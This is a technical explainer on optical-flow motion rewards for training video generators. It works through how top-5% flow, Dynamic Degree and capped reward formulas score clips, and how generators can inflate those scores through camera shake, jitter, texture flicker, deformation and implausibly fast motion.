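# Motion rewards for video generators and how they are gamed

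## What are motion rewards, and why are video generators given them?

A motion reward is a training score for video generators that goes up when a generated clip moves more, or moves better. Developers apply it in post-training, when a model that can already turn text or a still image into a few seconds of video is trained further to raise a score or fit stated preferences. The other scores used at this stage mostly measure how the frames look, how well they match the prompt, and how steady the picture is from one frame to the next. Training on those alone tends to produce clips in which almost nothing moves. Motion rewards are a common remedy, but a model can raise many of them without moving anything that matters.

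### How a generator makes a clip from noise

The generators in question are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both learn by undoing noise. In the flow-matching recipe, training begins with a real clip, which an autoencoder (a network that packs video into a smaller array of numbers and can unpack it again) compresses to an array $x_0$. The training program draws an array of random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

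$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The blend goes from the clean clip at $t=0$ to pure noise at $t=1$. The network receives the blend, $t$ and the prompt, and predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction the blend moves as $t$ increases. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over many clips.

Generation follows the same path backwards. The sampler starts from pure noise and uses the network's velocity to take a small step towards lower $t$, repeating until it reaches $t=0$, where the autoencoder decodes the result into frames. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, used sixteen such steps to make training clips of 53 frames, about three and a half seconds of video. The sampler denoises all the frames together. The loss has no specific term for movement, so the network learns the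 regular pattern of differences between frames that makes up a person walking from footage, along with everything else.

### Training against a reward

In post-training, the model typically generates several clips for each prompt, a reward scores each clip, and an update makes clips like the high-scoring ones more likely. Often the update changes only a small set of added weights and leaves the original network frozen. Updating a language model is straightforward because it assigns a probability to each word it produces, so the trainer can raise the probability of good answers. A diffusion model gives no such probability for a finished clip, and developers have four common ways around this.

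Reward-weighted regression treats the model's own clips as training data of unequal worth. The trainer adds fresh noise to a generated clip and runs the ordinary velocity regression on it, multiplied by the clip's reward relative to other clips for the same prompt, so that a good clip pulls the network towards itself and a bad one pushes it away. In the version that Choi and colleagues use, the loss is

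$$r\,\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{anchor}}\rVert^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $r$ is the relative reward and the second term can hold the network near an anchor such as the original model. Their default video runs set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the anchor.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of clips, a winner and a loser. If $d$ is the denoising error of the model in training minus that of a frozen copy, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-\beta(d_{\text{win}}-d_{\text{lose}}))$. It falls as the model gets better than the copy at denoising the winner and worse at denoising the loser. The pairs can come from people or from a reward model. *McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) samples several clips per prompt and pairs the clips its reward model scores highest and lowest.

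Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) came from language model training. In video generators, the sampler adds a little fresh noise during denoising so that a formula can calculate the probability of each noisy step. The trainer then scores a group of clips made for one prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the spread of the scores, and raises the probability of the steps that led to above-average clips.

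The remaining route, backpropagating through the reward, requires the reward to be a differentiable network. The gradient of the score passes back through the finished clip into the generator's weights, so it shows which changes to the pixels would have raised the score, while the other routes show only which clips scored well. This is efficient, but it also lets the generator exploit the reward's weaknesses more directly.

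### What optical flow measures

Many motion rewards rest on optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each pixel moved between two frames. If the camera is still and a ball moves twelve pixels across the picture from one frame to the next, the flow is twelve pixels on the ball and zero on the wall behind it. Most of this work estimates flow with RAFT, a neural network that Teed and Deng published in 2020. RAFT outputs a horizontal and a vertical displacement for each pixel and does not identify objects. If the camera swings instead of the ball, the wall gets large displacements too.

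The field's usual measure of how much a model's videos move relies on the same tool. VBench, a widely used suite of automatic tests for video generators, includes Dynamic Degree, the share of a model's videos that count as non-static, judged from the flow of their fastest pixels. Sampling settings can change this score without any change in training. In Choi and colleagues' tests, classifier-free guidance, a sampling setting that strengthens the prompt's influence, raised Dynamic Degree from 54.17 to 65.28 on Wan2.1-1.3B, a small text-to-video model, but lowered it from 64.63 to 47.97 on SkyReels, a model that animates a given picture. A gain in motion is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the baseline was sampled.

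### Why a reward for clean frames favours stillness

Some rewards directly favour stillness. A temporal-consistency score measures how alike neighbouring frames are, so it is highest when the frames are identical. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, showed this by repeating frames in edited clips for longer and longer stretches, up to a complete freeze. Average consistency, measured with the image network DINO, rose from 0.869 for the original clips to 1.000 for the frozen ones. A composite reward of the kind used in video editing, which included consistency, ranked a motion-suppressed version first in 97% of cases. Without the consistency component, the figure was 62%. Each original competed with three suppressed versions, so a score unaffected by motion would rank a suppressed one first about 75% of the time. The appearance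 components therefore did not favour stillness here. The 25 human raters chose the original over even the mildest suppression in 96% of votes.

Frame-quality rewards discourage motion more indirectly. HPSv3, a model of human preferences between images, scores a video one frame at a time, and repeating a frame doesn't raise the score. But a generator draws a standing horse better than a galloping one, and a frame late in an action may no longer fit the caption. To reduce that caption penalty, the Meituan LongCat Team counts only the best-scoring 30% of frames when it checks a clip against its caption (*LongCat-Video Technical Report*, 2025). Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the motion scores and the visual-quality scores in their preference data. Training a generator only for better frames therefore tends to produce clips with less motion.

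Training runs have confirmed this loss of movement, now called motion collapse. In *GraftOOD*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained Wan2.1-1.3B on HPSv3 alone. In the run that raised the score most, from 4.70 to 8.10, Dynamic Degree fell from 48.61 to 4.86. Two other training methods in the same comparison raised HPSv3 less and lost less motion. Yang and colleagues found a similar loss with DPO on another generator, a drop from 42.50 to 32.64, while its overall VBench score went up. Li and colleagues used backpropagation with a composite reward and saw motion fall by 61% on one editing model. Motion doesn't always fall, though. In their smaller test, on a different model and only eight source videos, the same reward left motion 19% higher than before.

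Some developers add a motion reward to offset other rewards that favour static clips. The Meituan team trains with one alongside HPSv3 to counteract HPSv3's pull towards such clips. Choi and colleagues added a score computed from RAFT optical flow, and Dynamic Degree, which had dropped to single figures under their other rewards, ended at 75.00, above its level before reward training. When Fu and colleagues added a RAFT reward to HPSv3, motion still declined, but by less. Other methods leave the reward as it is and change the training. Yang and colleagues reweight their DPO pairs so that those with a nearly still winner count for less, and Fu and colleagues mix in videos from stronger generators as examples to imitate.

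### Three families of motion reward

Flow statistics are the simplest motion rewards. A developer runs RAFT, an optical flow model, on pairs of frames and reduces the resulting motion vectors to one number, often the average length of the longest ones. The score takes little compute and needs no human labels, and the developer can write out its full formula and see what would raise it.

Learned judges score motion with a trained model instead of a formula. The judge may be a network trained on human judgements, like the motion head of VideoAlign, a reward model that also grades visual quality and prompt alignment, or it may be a general vision-language model following a written rubric. People can tell a stride from a wobble, and a network trained on their judgements might learn to as well. It can also learn unintended preferences. The Meituan team found that its judge favoured certain colours,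 and switched to greyscale video to focus it on movement. Some judges presented as measures of motion quality have also rated frozen clips above moving ones.

The third family compares the motion in a generated clip with motion from real footage or a physical simulation. In video editing, the source clip can serve as the reference, and one baseline that Li and colleagues tested adds a term for how closely the edited clip's flow matches the source's. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for models that animate a picture, bases its reward on optical flow and on the tracks of points followed over a longer period. It trains the reward model against the generator to guard against gaming. Comparison can capture the kind of motion as well as the amount, if the reference suits the scene.

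The families overlap in practice. Choi and colleagues' training mixture contains both a VideoAlign motion score and a flow statistic.

### Reward hacking, and how strong the evidence for it is

Reward hacking means raising a score without delivering what it was meant to measure. A typical sign is that the training score keeps rising while some outside measure falls. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a study of training by backpropagation, a model trained on PickScore, which scores images by human preference, soon fell well below its starting point on the overall score of VBench-2.0. A model trained on VideoAlign improved for a while and then declined. Curves like these show that something has gone wrong, but finding out what requires watching the videos.

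Motion collapse is a form of reward hacking in which the generator produces nearly still video. A motion reward prevents this but makes other hacks possible, because a score for the amount of movement doesn't measure what moves or why. One prompt in Yang and colleagues' paper asks for a slow-motion close-up of roasted coffee beans falling into an empty bowl. A perfect clip of this would have modest optical flow. A clip of a motionless bowl filmed by a badly shaking camera could have much more, and a reward based only on flow would then rank it higher. A prompt for a roller skater calls for much more movement than the coffee beans do. Optical flow alone can't show how much movement a scene should have or what should move.

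Reports of such exploits differ a great deal in strength, and it pays to keep four grades apart.

- Some exploits have been seen to grow in training. Someone followed a run and watched the score rise together with the unwanted behaviour. Fu and colleagues' curves for HPSv3 and Dynamic Degree are evidence of this grade, though for a reward that favours stillness.
- Some artefacts turn up in generated videos and inflate a motion score, without any sign that training on that score produced them. One of Fu and colleagues' models reached a Dynamic Degree of 58.26, the highest in its comparison, and a sample basketball clip showed the player's body deforming. They suggest that deformation may explain the number, since RAFT registers a melting arm as movement. The model had trained on HPSv3 and example videos, with no flow reward at all.
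- Other exploits follow from the formula. The flow score that Choi and colleagues used for text-to-video has no term that separates the camera from the subject, so a pan of the same speed in pixels earns as much as a sprint. Anyone can check this on paper. Whether a generator in training would find its way there is a separate question.
- Then there are precautions, which designers take against exploits that they have thought of. Li and colleagues train their reward model to reject clips in which every frame has received its own random shift and distortion, so that jitter does not pass for motion. For SkyReels, Choi and colleagues subtract the typical flow of the whole picture and stop paying above a set speed. A safeguard of this sort is good evidence of what its designers feared, and weak evidence that any model ever did it.

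## How is movement in a video turned into a score?

The common scores based on optical flow start by reducing the flow between two frames to a single length in pixels. They differ in how they combine the lengths from many pairs of frames into one number for the clip, which determines how much a generator gains by producing more motion.

### From two frames to one length

For a pair of frames of height $H$ and width $W$, RAFT's two displacements per pixel make $2 \times H \times W$ numbers, or 512,000 for frames 400 pixels high and 640 wide. The program combines the two displacements at each pixel by Pythagoras' theorem, so a pixel that moves 6 pixels left and 8 down gets a length of 10. This step discards direction, so a walk to the left counts the same as a walk to the right.

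That leaves 256,000 lengths. Averaging all of them would work badly for ordinary videos, in which something fairly small moves in front of something still. If a walker covers 3% of the frame and moves 8 pixels while the background stays put, the average over the frame is 0.24 pixels, the same as if the whole picture had slid by a quarter of a pixel. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *VBench*, average only the largest 5% of the lengths, with small moving objects in mind. In symbols, the top-5% flow of a frame pair is

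$$m = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} \lVert u(p) \rVert_2$$

where $u(p)$ is the displacement at pixel $p$ and $S$ is the set of the fastest 5% of pixels. In a 400 × 640 frame, $S$ holds 12,800 pixels.

Choi and colleagues, who use the same statistic, describe it as measuring how fast the moving part of the scene travels rather than how much of the frame moves. This is true when the moving part fills at least 5% of the frame. If it is smaller, still pixels make up the rest of $S$ and lower the average. A walker who covers 3% of the frame gets a score equal to 60% of her speed, and one who covers 1% gets 20%. A distant walker also crosses fewer pixels at the same pace, which lowers her score further.

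The formula does not use the position of the fastest pixels, which may all belong to one person or be scattered across the frame. The program selects them again for each pair of frames.

### Dynamic Degree: from a length to a verdict

Huang and colleagues added Dynamic Degree to VBench because some generators produced static clips even when the prompt described movement, which gave them an unfair advantage on VBench's consistency tests. The prompts for Dynamic Degree describe animals, vehicles and other things moving, so a static clip fails all of them.

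The *VBench* paper describes top-5% flow as the basis for deciding whether a clip is static, without giving a cut-off. Kim, Jo and Kim (2026), in *Edited Endpoints as Partial Goals for Image-to-Video Generation*, a study of models that animate a picture, write out the rule in full:

1. Thin the clip to roughly 8 frames per second by keeping every $n$-th frame, where $n$ is the frame rate divided by 8, rounded, and at least 1.
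2. Run RAFT on each pair of neighbouring frames that remain, and calculate the top-5% flow.
3. Compare each result with a threshold of $6 \times \min(H,W)/256$ pixels.
4. Call the clip dynamic if at least $4N/16$ pairs, rounded, exceed the threshold, where $N$ is the number of frames kept.

Dynamic Degree is the percentage of a model's clips that pass.

The threshold is about 2.3% of the frame's shorter side, or six pixels when that side is 256 pixels. It is 9.375 pixels for a 400 × 640 frame, 11.25 for 480 × 832 and 16.5 for 704 × 1280. The threshold has to scale because doubling the resolution of the same footage doubles its displacements in pixels.

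The rule requires movement in only part of a clip. Choi and colleagues trained with clips of 53 frames at 15 frames per second. The program divides 15 by 8, rounds the result to 2, and keeps every second frame. That gives 27 frames and 26 pairs, and 7 of those pairs have to pass. About a second of movement is therefore enough for a clip of three and a half seconds to count as dynamic, even if nothing moves for the rest of it.

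The verdict also makes the final percentage rather coarse. Choi and colleagues generated one clip per prompt, and the scores from their own Wan2.1 runs all fit a count out of 72. The untrained model's 54.17 corresponds to 39 clips, and the trained model's 75.00 to 54. Changing the verdict on one clip moves the score by 1.4 points, so a gap of two or three points between models could reflect a difference of only two clips.

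Huang and colleagues checked each of their measures against the judgments of people who watched pairs of clips and chose the better one on that measure alone. They report that the measures correlate highly with human preferences. The clips came from four generators of the time, so the result supports using the measures to compare ordinary generators. It gives much weaker support for using them as training targets, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including clips unlike any the annotators saw.

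### A raw sum as a training reward

Top-5% flow soon moved from testing into training. Furuta, Zen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback*, wanted generators to show objects moving and colliding properly, and compared several kinds of reward for the purpose. One was optical flow. They took the top-5% flow between successive frames, following VBench, and added it up over the clip:

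$$r = \eta \sum_{k} m_k + \gamma$$

Here $m_k$ is the top-5% flow of the $k$-th pair of frames, and $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are constants that the developer chooses. The formula has no threshold, no upper limit, and no correction for resolution or clip length, so the same steady movement scores twice as high in a clip twice as long. This does no harm within one training run, where all the clips have the same format, but it makes raw scores from different projects impossible to compare.

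The constant $\eta$ scales down the raw scores, which are large. The untrained model scored about 370 on the training prompts and 410 on the test prompts, and training changed these scores by only a few per cent. In reward-weighted regression, one of the methods Furuta and colleagues used, a reward of 370 would make each update hundreds of times larger than a reward near 1 would. They tried values of $\eta$ from 0.005 to 1 and kept the best. At 0.005, a raw score of 370 becomes 1.85, which is similar to the image-based scores of 1.5 to 2 in the same comparison.

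The other constant, $\gamma$, adds the same amount to every clip's reward, which reduces the relative advantage of the fastest clips. With $\eta$ at 0.005, raw scores of 300 and 400 become 1.5 and 2.0, a ratio of 1.33. Adding 1 to both makes the ratio 1.2. Furuta and colleagues found that the shift mattered for the image-based scores, but for optical flow the scaling mattered instead. Neither constant changes the order of the clips, so they don't affect which of two clips wins in direct preference optimisation.

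### A capped average as a training reward

Choi and colleagues keep the top-5% flow but change what happens afterwards. Their dynamic-tracking reward looks at eight pairs of adjacent frames, spread evenly over the 53 frames of the clip. The pairs begin at frames 1, 8, 16, 23, 30, 37, 45 and 52. The program runs RAFT at the size at which the generator made the clip, with no resizing, and calculates the top-5% flow $m_k$ of each pair. It then divides by a threshold $\tau$, caps the result at 1 and averages:

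$$R = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} \min\!\left(\frac{m_k}{\tau},\, 1\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{6\min(H,W)}{256}$$

The result lies between 0, for a frozen clip, and 1, for a clip in which all eight pairs reach the threshold.

The program applies the cap to each pair before averaging, so one very fast pair can add at most an eighth to the score, and a clip cannot make up for seven still moments with a single violent one. In Furuta and colleagues' sum, a single violent moment can make up for many still ones, because a pair with a flow of 100 pixels counts as much as twenty pairs with a flow of 5.

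Using eight pairs also saves computation, but it leaves out most of the clip. A 53-frame clip has 52 transitions between consecutive frames, and 44 of them are not used in the reward. A quick gesture that falls between two of the chosen pairs adds nothing to the score.

The cap also limits how much the flow term can contribute when a developer combines several rewards. In Choi and colleagues' default mixture, the dynamic-tracking reward has a weight of 0.7. VideoAlign's scores for prompt alignment and motion quality have weights of 1.5 and 1.0, and two versions of the HPSv3 score have 0.1 each. Because the flow term can't exceed 1, it adds at most 0.7 to a clip's total, however fast the clip is. An uncapped sum could outweigh all the other rewards unless the developer gave it a very small weight.

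Choi and colleagues used this version for Wan2.1 and a modified one for SkyReels.

### A worked example

Clip A is an invented example, and the author calculated the figures for it and its variants. It has 53 frames at 15 per second, each 640 pixels wide and 400 high. A person who takes up 3% of the frame walks in front of a still background, moving 8 pixels between consecutive frames. Over the whole clip the person moves 416 pixels, about two thirds of the frame's width.

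The fastest 5% of pixels include the whole person, at 8 pixels each, and another 2% of the frame that stands still. The top-5% flow is

$$m = \frac{3 \times 8 + 2 \times 0}{5} = 4.8 \text{ pixels}$$

The threshold is $6 \times 400 / 256 = 9.375$ pixels, so each pair earns $4.8 / 9.375 \approx 0.51$. All eight pairs are alike, and the reward for the clip is also 0.51. (The calculation assumes perfect flow. RAFT's estimates blur somewhat at the edges of things, which would change the number a little.)

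A reward of 0.51 seems low for a clip that fully matches a prompt for a walking person. To earn the full reward, a person of this size would have to move 15.6 pixels per frame and would cross the whole picture in under three seconds. A person who filled at least 5% of the frame would need to move only 9.375 pixels per frame.

Doubling the resolution of clip A leaves its reward at 0.51. The person now moves 16 pixels per frame, the top-5% flow is 9.6, and the threshold is 18.75.

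### Why frame rate matters

The threshold adjusts for the size of the frame but not for the time between frames. The training reward from Choi and colleagues compares frames 1/15 of a second apart, while the VBench rule, at 15 frames per second, compares frames 2/15 of a second apart. Both use the same threshold in pixels, so a subject must move twice as fast to reach it under the training reward. In a 400 × 640 clip, a subject that fills at least 5% of the frame passes VBench's threshold at about 70 pixels per second but needs about 141 for the full reward.

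Clip A earns about half of the training reward, but VBench counts it as dynamic. In VBench's frame pairs, the person moves 16 pixels, which gives a top-5% flow of 9.6. This is just above the threshold of 9.375, so every pair passes.

The verdict would change if the same walk appeared in a clip at 16 or 24 frames per second. The program would keep every second frame at 16 or every third at 24, so the kept frames would be exactly 1/8 of a second apart. The person would move 15 pixels in that time, the top-5% flow would be 9.0, and the clip would count as static. The only difference is that these frame rates divide evenly by 8. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem because all their clips ran at 8, 16 or 24 frames per second.

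The training reward depends even more on frame rate, because it always uses adjacent frames. At 24 frames per second, the person in clip A moves 5 pixels per frame, and the reward drops from 0.51 to 0.32. Choi and colleagues generated every training clip at 15 frames per second, so this did not affect their comparisons. Anyone who applies the formula to a generator with a different frame rate has to change the threshold or the frame spacing.

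### What each score rewards in training

The table compares the three scoring methods on clip A and four variants of it. In the faster variants, the person turns around at the edge of the frame whenever necessary, and the numbers do not account for these turns.

| Clip (400 × 640, 53 frames, 15 per second) | Top-5% flow, adjacent frames | Uncapped sum over 52 pairs | Capped average of 8 pairs | Dynamic Degree verdict |
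|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A at half speed | 2.4 | 125 | 0.26 | static |
| Clip A | 4.8 | 250 | 0.51 | dynamic |
| Clip A at double speed | 9.6 | 499 | 1.00 | dynamic |
| Clip A at four times the speed | 19.2 | 998 | 1.00 | dynamic |
| Double speed for one second, still for the rest | 9.6, then 0 | 144 | 0.25 or 0.38 | dynamic |

The uncapped sum rises in proportion to speed. Its largest gap is between the two fastest clips, at 499 and 998, so the pressure to move more is greatest for clips that already move a lot. If a generator finds a way to make frames differ wildly from one another, the formula sets no limit on its reward. But the sum also distinguishes between any two amounts of movement, however small, so it provides a usable signal even when a model's clips are almost still.

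The capped average also distinguishes between small amounts of movement, but the reward is flat above the threshold. Going from double to four times the speed doesn't change the reward, so the formula removes the incentive for implausibly fast motion without penalizing it. Choi and colleagues subtract the average reward of the eight clips made for the same prompt. Once all eight clips reach the threshold in every pair, they have the same flow score, so the subtraction cancels it and the other rewards alone determine which clips the model learns to imitate.

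The yes/no verdict would make the poorest training signal of the three, and neither Furuta and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues trained on it. It gives the same result for clip A as for a clip four times as fast, and for a half-speed walk as for a photograph. If all of a generator's clips fail, the verdict doesn't show which one came closest. Suppose 5% of a model's clips pass, a level to which reward training has reduced some generators, and each clip passes or fails independently. Then about two thirds of groups of eight would contain no passing clip, and the verdict would not affect the update for those prompts. Backpropagation through the verdict would fail altogether, because a small change to the pixels almost never changes the answer, so the gradient is zero. The capped average has the same weakness above its threshold but works normally below it.

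In the last row of the table, a person rushes for one second and then stands still. VBench's verdict on this clip is dynamic, but the training reward's capped average is only 0.25 or 0.38, depending on how many of its eight pairs fall within that second. That is less than clip A earns for a steady walk, and about the same as the score for the half-speed walk, which VBench calls static. The capped average therefore favours sustained movement more strongly than the verdict does.

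Even so, the training reward and the benchmark use the same flow network, the same 5% of pixels and the same expression for the threshold. A generator that earns the full reward at 15 frames per second will nearly always pass Dynamic Degree, since the reward requires twice the speed. The high Dynamic Degree of Choi and colleagues' trained model is therefore good evidence that the training raised top-5% flow, but weak evidence that the videos contain more of the movement described in the prompts, because any flaw in the statistic would raise both the reward and the benchmark score.

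## How can a video score high on optical flow without meaningful movement?

Top-5% flow doesn't measure what made the fastest pixels shift or whether anything in the scene moved to a new place, so several kinds of faulty video score well. Four invented clips show how well they score compared with clip A, in which a person walks across a 400 × 640 frame at 8 pixels per frame. Clip A earns 0.51 from Choi and colleagues' capped reward.

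- Clip B is a still photograph that jumps 10 pixels to the right in one frame and 10 pixels back in the next, from beginning to end.
- Clip C is a still photograph in which a patch of fine texture, say foliage, flickers. The patch covers 5% of the frame. The flow network mistakes the flicker for a movement of 5 pixels or, in a worse case, 10.
- Clip D is a still photograph that zooms in by 3.5% in one frame and out again in the next.
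- Clip E shows the person from clip A moving at 20 pixels per frame.

| Clip (400 × 640, 53 frames, 15 per second) | Top-5% flow | Uncapped sum over 52 pairs | Capped average of 8 pairs | Dynamic Degree verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: walking person | 4.8 | 250 | 0.51 | dynamic |
| B: shaken photograph | 10 | 520 | 1.00 | static |
| C: flicker mistaken for 5 pixels | 5 | 260 | 0.53 | static |
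| C: flicker mistaken for 10 pixels | 10 | 520 | 1.00 | dynamic |
| D: photograph zoomed in and out | about 12 | just over 600 | 1.00 | static |
| E: person at 20 pixels per frame | 12 | 624 | 1.00 | dynamic |

The figures are based on a perfect flow estimate, except for the deliberate error in clip C. The shaken photograph scores about twice as high as the walking person.

### Camera shake and drift

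The flow estimate for clip B is correct. Every pixel does shift by 10, so every pair of frames clears the threshold of 9.375. The score counts camera movement like any other movement, and because it ignores direction, equal shifts to the right and left add up instead of canceling. By the last frame, the photograph is back where it started with an uncapped sum of 520, while the walker has moved 416 pixels with a sum of 250.

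A viewer would reject clip B at once because it looks like footage from a camera bolted to an engine, but would be less likely to reject drift. A steady sideways pan over a motionless landscape earns the full training reward at 9.4 pixels per frame. At half that speed, the picture takes about nine seconds to slide by its own width, which looks like ordinary camerawork and still passes Dynamic Degree.

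In a zoom, displacement grows with distance from the centre. A corner lies 377 pixels from the centre, so the 3.5% zoom in clip D moves it by 13 pixels, while a subject in the middle hardly moves. The fastest 5% of pixels are all in the four corners and move about 12 pixels on average. A zoom of 2.7% per frame would be enough for the full reward.

VBench classifies clips B and D as static only because of which frames it compares. At 15 frames per second it compares every second frame, and in both clips those frames are identical. At 24 frames per second it compares every third frame, which captures the shake, so it classifies both clips as dynamic. Clips with steady movement that earn the full training reward nearly always pass Dynamic Degree, but clips with rapid vibration can fail.

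Camera movement appears to supply much of the flow in ordinary generated video. *RECAP-Forcing* (2026), a method for keeping minute-long videos consistent, includes a test that separates camera motion, such as a pan, from object motion. The test uses RAFT to estimate the flow between frames about half a second apart, then fits a single homography to that flow. A homography is a geometric transformation that describes how the picture of a flat or very distant scene changes when the camera moves. Flow that fits it counts as camera motion, and the rest counts as object motion. Over 128 prompts, the unmodified generator had an average camera flow of 1.20 and an average object flow of 0.71, so the camera supplied about 63% of the total. The true share may be higher, because a travelling camera shifts near things more than far ones. No homography can reproduce that difference, so the test counts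 it as object motion.

### Frame-to-frame jitter

Jitter gives each frame its own small random displacement. As with clip B, the flow estimate is correct and the displacements don't add up to sustained movement, but random jitter passes VBench's test more reliably than clip B's regular shake. Suppose each frame of a still photograph shifts randomly, with a standard deviation of 6 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Any two frames then lie about 10.6 pixels apart on average, whether or not they are neighbours, because their offsets are independent. The capped reward is about 0.83. Roughly 14 of VBench's 26 frame pairs would exceed its threshold, and only 7 need to, so the photograph would nearly always count as dynamic.

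A trembling patch of 12,800 pixels, about 113 by 113, scores as much as a trembling frame because the statistic averages only the fastest 5% of pixels. The viewer sees a tree or a face quiver in an otherwise calm shot.

The evidence for this exploit is the calculation above and the fact that Li and colleagues, as a precaution, trained their reward model to reject jittered clips.

### Texture flicker

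Flicker inflates the score by making the flow estimate wrong, whereas camera shake and jitter inflate it even when the flow is correct. A flow network matches each point in one frame to the most similar place in the next, which assumes that the point looks much the same in both. If a generator redraws a bank of leaves slightly differently in every frame, the best match for a given leaf may be another leaf a few pixels away. RAFT outputs a displacement for every pixel even when the match is wrong, and the score counts that displacement as movement.

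Averaging only the fastest 5% of pixels makes this worse, because a pixel is more likely to be included when the network overestimates its displacement than when it underestimates it. Flow errors aren't confined to leaves. *Zero-Shot Personalized Camera Motion Control for Image-to-Video Synthesis* (2025) avoids comparing optical flow directly, partly because flow often has significant errors near boundaries.

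In clip C, a flickering patch that the network mistakes for 5 pixels of movement earns 5 / 9.375 ≈ 0.53, slightly more than the walking person. To someone watching at normal speed, the patch might look like leaves in a light wind. Flicker can also top up real movement. If clip A's person, who covers 3% of the frame, walks past a patch that covers 2% and flickers by an apparent 10 pixels, the top-5% flow becomes

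$$m = \frac{3 \times 8 + 2 \times 10}{5} = 8.8 \text{ pixels}$$

and the reward rises from 0.51 to 0.94, although the person walks no faster.

Flow networks are known to struggle with such textures. *RECAP-Forcing* uses optical flow to decide which parts of a video are new and worth remembering. Its stated limitations include rain, spray and rippling water, which it may repeatedly mark as new because it can't trace them from frame to frame. This shows that the matching fails but not how large the false displacements are, so the 5 and 10 pixels in clip C are assumptions. The mechanism follows from how flow estimation works, but how much reward a generator could collect from it is uncertain.

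### Background wobble and deformation

A distorted background can raise a video's optical flow score. The typical faults listed in *Illusion or Integrity?* (Xue, Fei and colleagues, 2026) include background slide, in which a flat region such as a wall moves at odds with the camera, and rubber-sheet warps, in which a background that should be rigid stretches. Videos with these faults may still look plausible. A flow network can measure a stretching wall as accurately as a walking leg, and the top-5% statistic includes no check on whether the moving pixels behave like a solid object.

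*Measuring 3D Spatial Geometric Consistency in Dynamic Video Generation* (Dou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives further examples: buildings that distort as the camera passes, a workbench that sticks to the piece of wood moving on it, and distant mountains that narrow as a skier approaches. To score background instability, their program masks out everything that moves independently, divides the remaining background into pieces by depth, and estimates the camera's movement from each piece separately. In a rigid scene these estimates agree, and the score rises as they diverge. The score was 0.053 for ordinary web videos and 0.061 for driving footage.

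Dou and colleagues report this instability score alongside Dynamic Degree for ten generators, most of them several years old. Seine had the highest Dynamic Degree, 89.8%, and an instability of 0.284. Latte came second with 85.6% and had the worst instability, 0.323. Cosmos had the steadiest backgrounds, at 0.072, but a Dynamic Degree of only 64.6%. Across all ten, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.6. With so few models, this is only suggestive, and it doesn't establish the cause, since a generator that attempts more movement may break its backgrounds more often. Videos can also score high with little instability, as real footage of robot arms at work did, with a Dynamic Degree of 98% and an instability of 0.064.

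The evidence is stronger for deformation than for jitter or flicker because people have found deformation in the output of generators that score high on motion. Examples include the models in Dou and colleagues' table and the deformed basketball player in the clip from Fu and colleagues' model. In both cases the deformation appeared without training on a flow reward. *Fréchet Video Motion Distance* (2024) had already criticised Dynamic Degree more generally for favouring high-quality and low-quality videos alike.

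### Hard cuts

Flow estimation assumes that most of what is visible in the first frame is still in view in the second. A cut to a different picture breaks this assumption across the whole frame. The network still returns a displacement for each pixel, and these displacements may be large even though they don't correspond to any actual movement.

How much a cut raises the score depends on how the score combines frame pairs. In Furuta and colleagues' uncapped sum, a single cut can add more than many pairs of steady walking. The same cut adds at most an eighth to the capped reward, and it supplies only one of the seven passing pairs that a clip like these needs for Dynamic Degree.

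Kim and colleagues mention, citing earlier work, that discontinuities and camera drift can raise flow scores. In their own experiments, they gave image-to-video models an edited version of the input picture as a required last frame. On HunyuanVideo-1.5, this often produced a jump at the end of the clip. Their Hard-Cut score, which measures how far the similarity of the least similar neighbouring frames falls below the clip's median, rose from 3.5 to 13.0. The least similar frames were at the point where the required frame took over in 96% of these clips, compared with 2% of clips made without one. Dynamic Degree hardly changed, at 51.5% without the required frame and 52.6% with it.

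There is no sign that a single cut inflates Dynamic Degree, and there is good reason to expect that it can't. In theory, a cut could still inflate an uncapped sum of optical flow, but viewers would notice it more easily than any other exploit listed here except violent shaking.

### Implausibly fast motion

In clip E, the flow is accurate and the camera is still, but the person moves two and a half times as fast as in clip A, which is enough for the full reward. If the figure is 160 pixels tall and represents someone 1.7 metres tall, clip A shows an ordinary walking pace of about 1.3 metres per second, and clip E shows a running speed of 3.2 metres per second. If the legs still move as they would in a walk, the person appears to glide over the ground, or the footage looks sped up.

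This happens because the score measures speed in pixels per frame, without accounting for the subject's size or how such a subject moves. The distortion is greatest for subjects that fill much less than 5% of the frame. A person of the same build who covers only 1% of the frame would have to move 47 pixels per frame to get the full reward, which is about 13 metres per second, faster than any human sprinter. So even with its cap, the reward favours making a distant walker move implausibly fast.

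The evidence for this exploit is the formula, together with Choi and colleagues' precautions, the cap and the speed limit for SkyReels.

### How much of a generator's flow is artefact?

Even if all of these mechanisms exist, they could account for little of the flow in practice. *GeoFlow* (Ackermann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to test this. It trained a generator for something other than motion and found that the flow decreased.

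One paper used GRPO to train Wan2.1-1.3B for 300 steps on a reward for geometric consistency. For the geometric half of the reward, a network estimates the scene's depth and the camera's position, which are used to calculate the flow that a completely rigid scene would show. The reward falls when the observed flow differs from this prediction or when the depths in the two frames disagree. The appearance half shifts the first frame along the observed flow and compares the result with the second frame, using features from the image network DINOv2. This half falls when an object's appearance changes as it moves.

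After training, the backgrounds were steadier and objects kept their shape better. Average optical flow also fell 63%, from 6.9 to 2.6 pixels. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the new videos may feel less dynamic, but they call the raw numbers misleading. They argue that untrained generators often produce high flow through texture drift, background wobble and deformation, and that flow-estimation networks such as RAFT make more errors on the inconsistent frames these generators produce.

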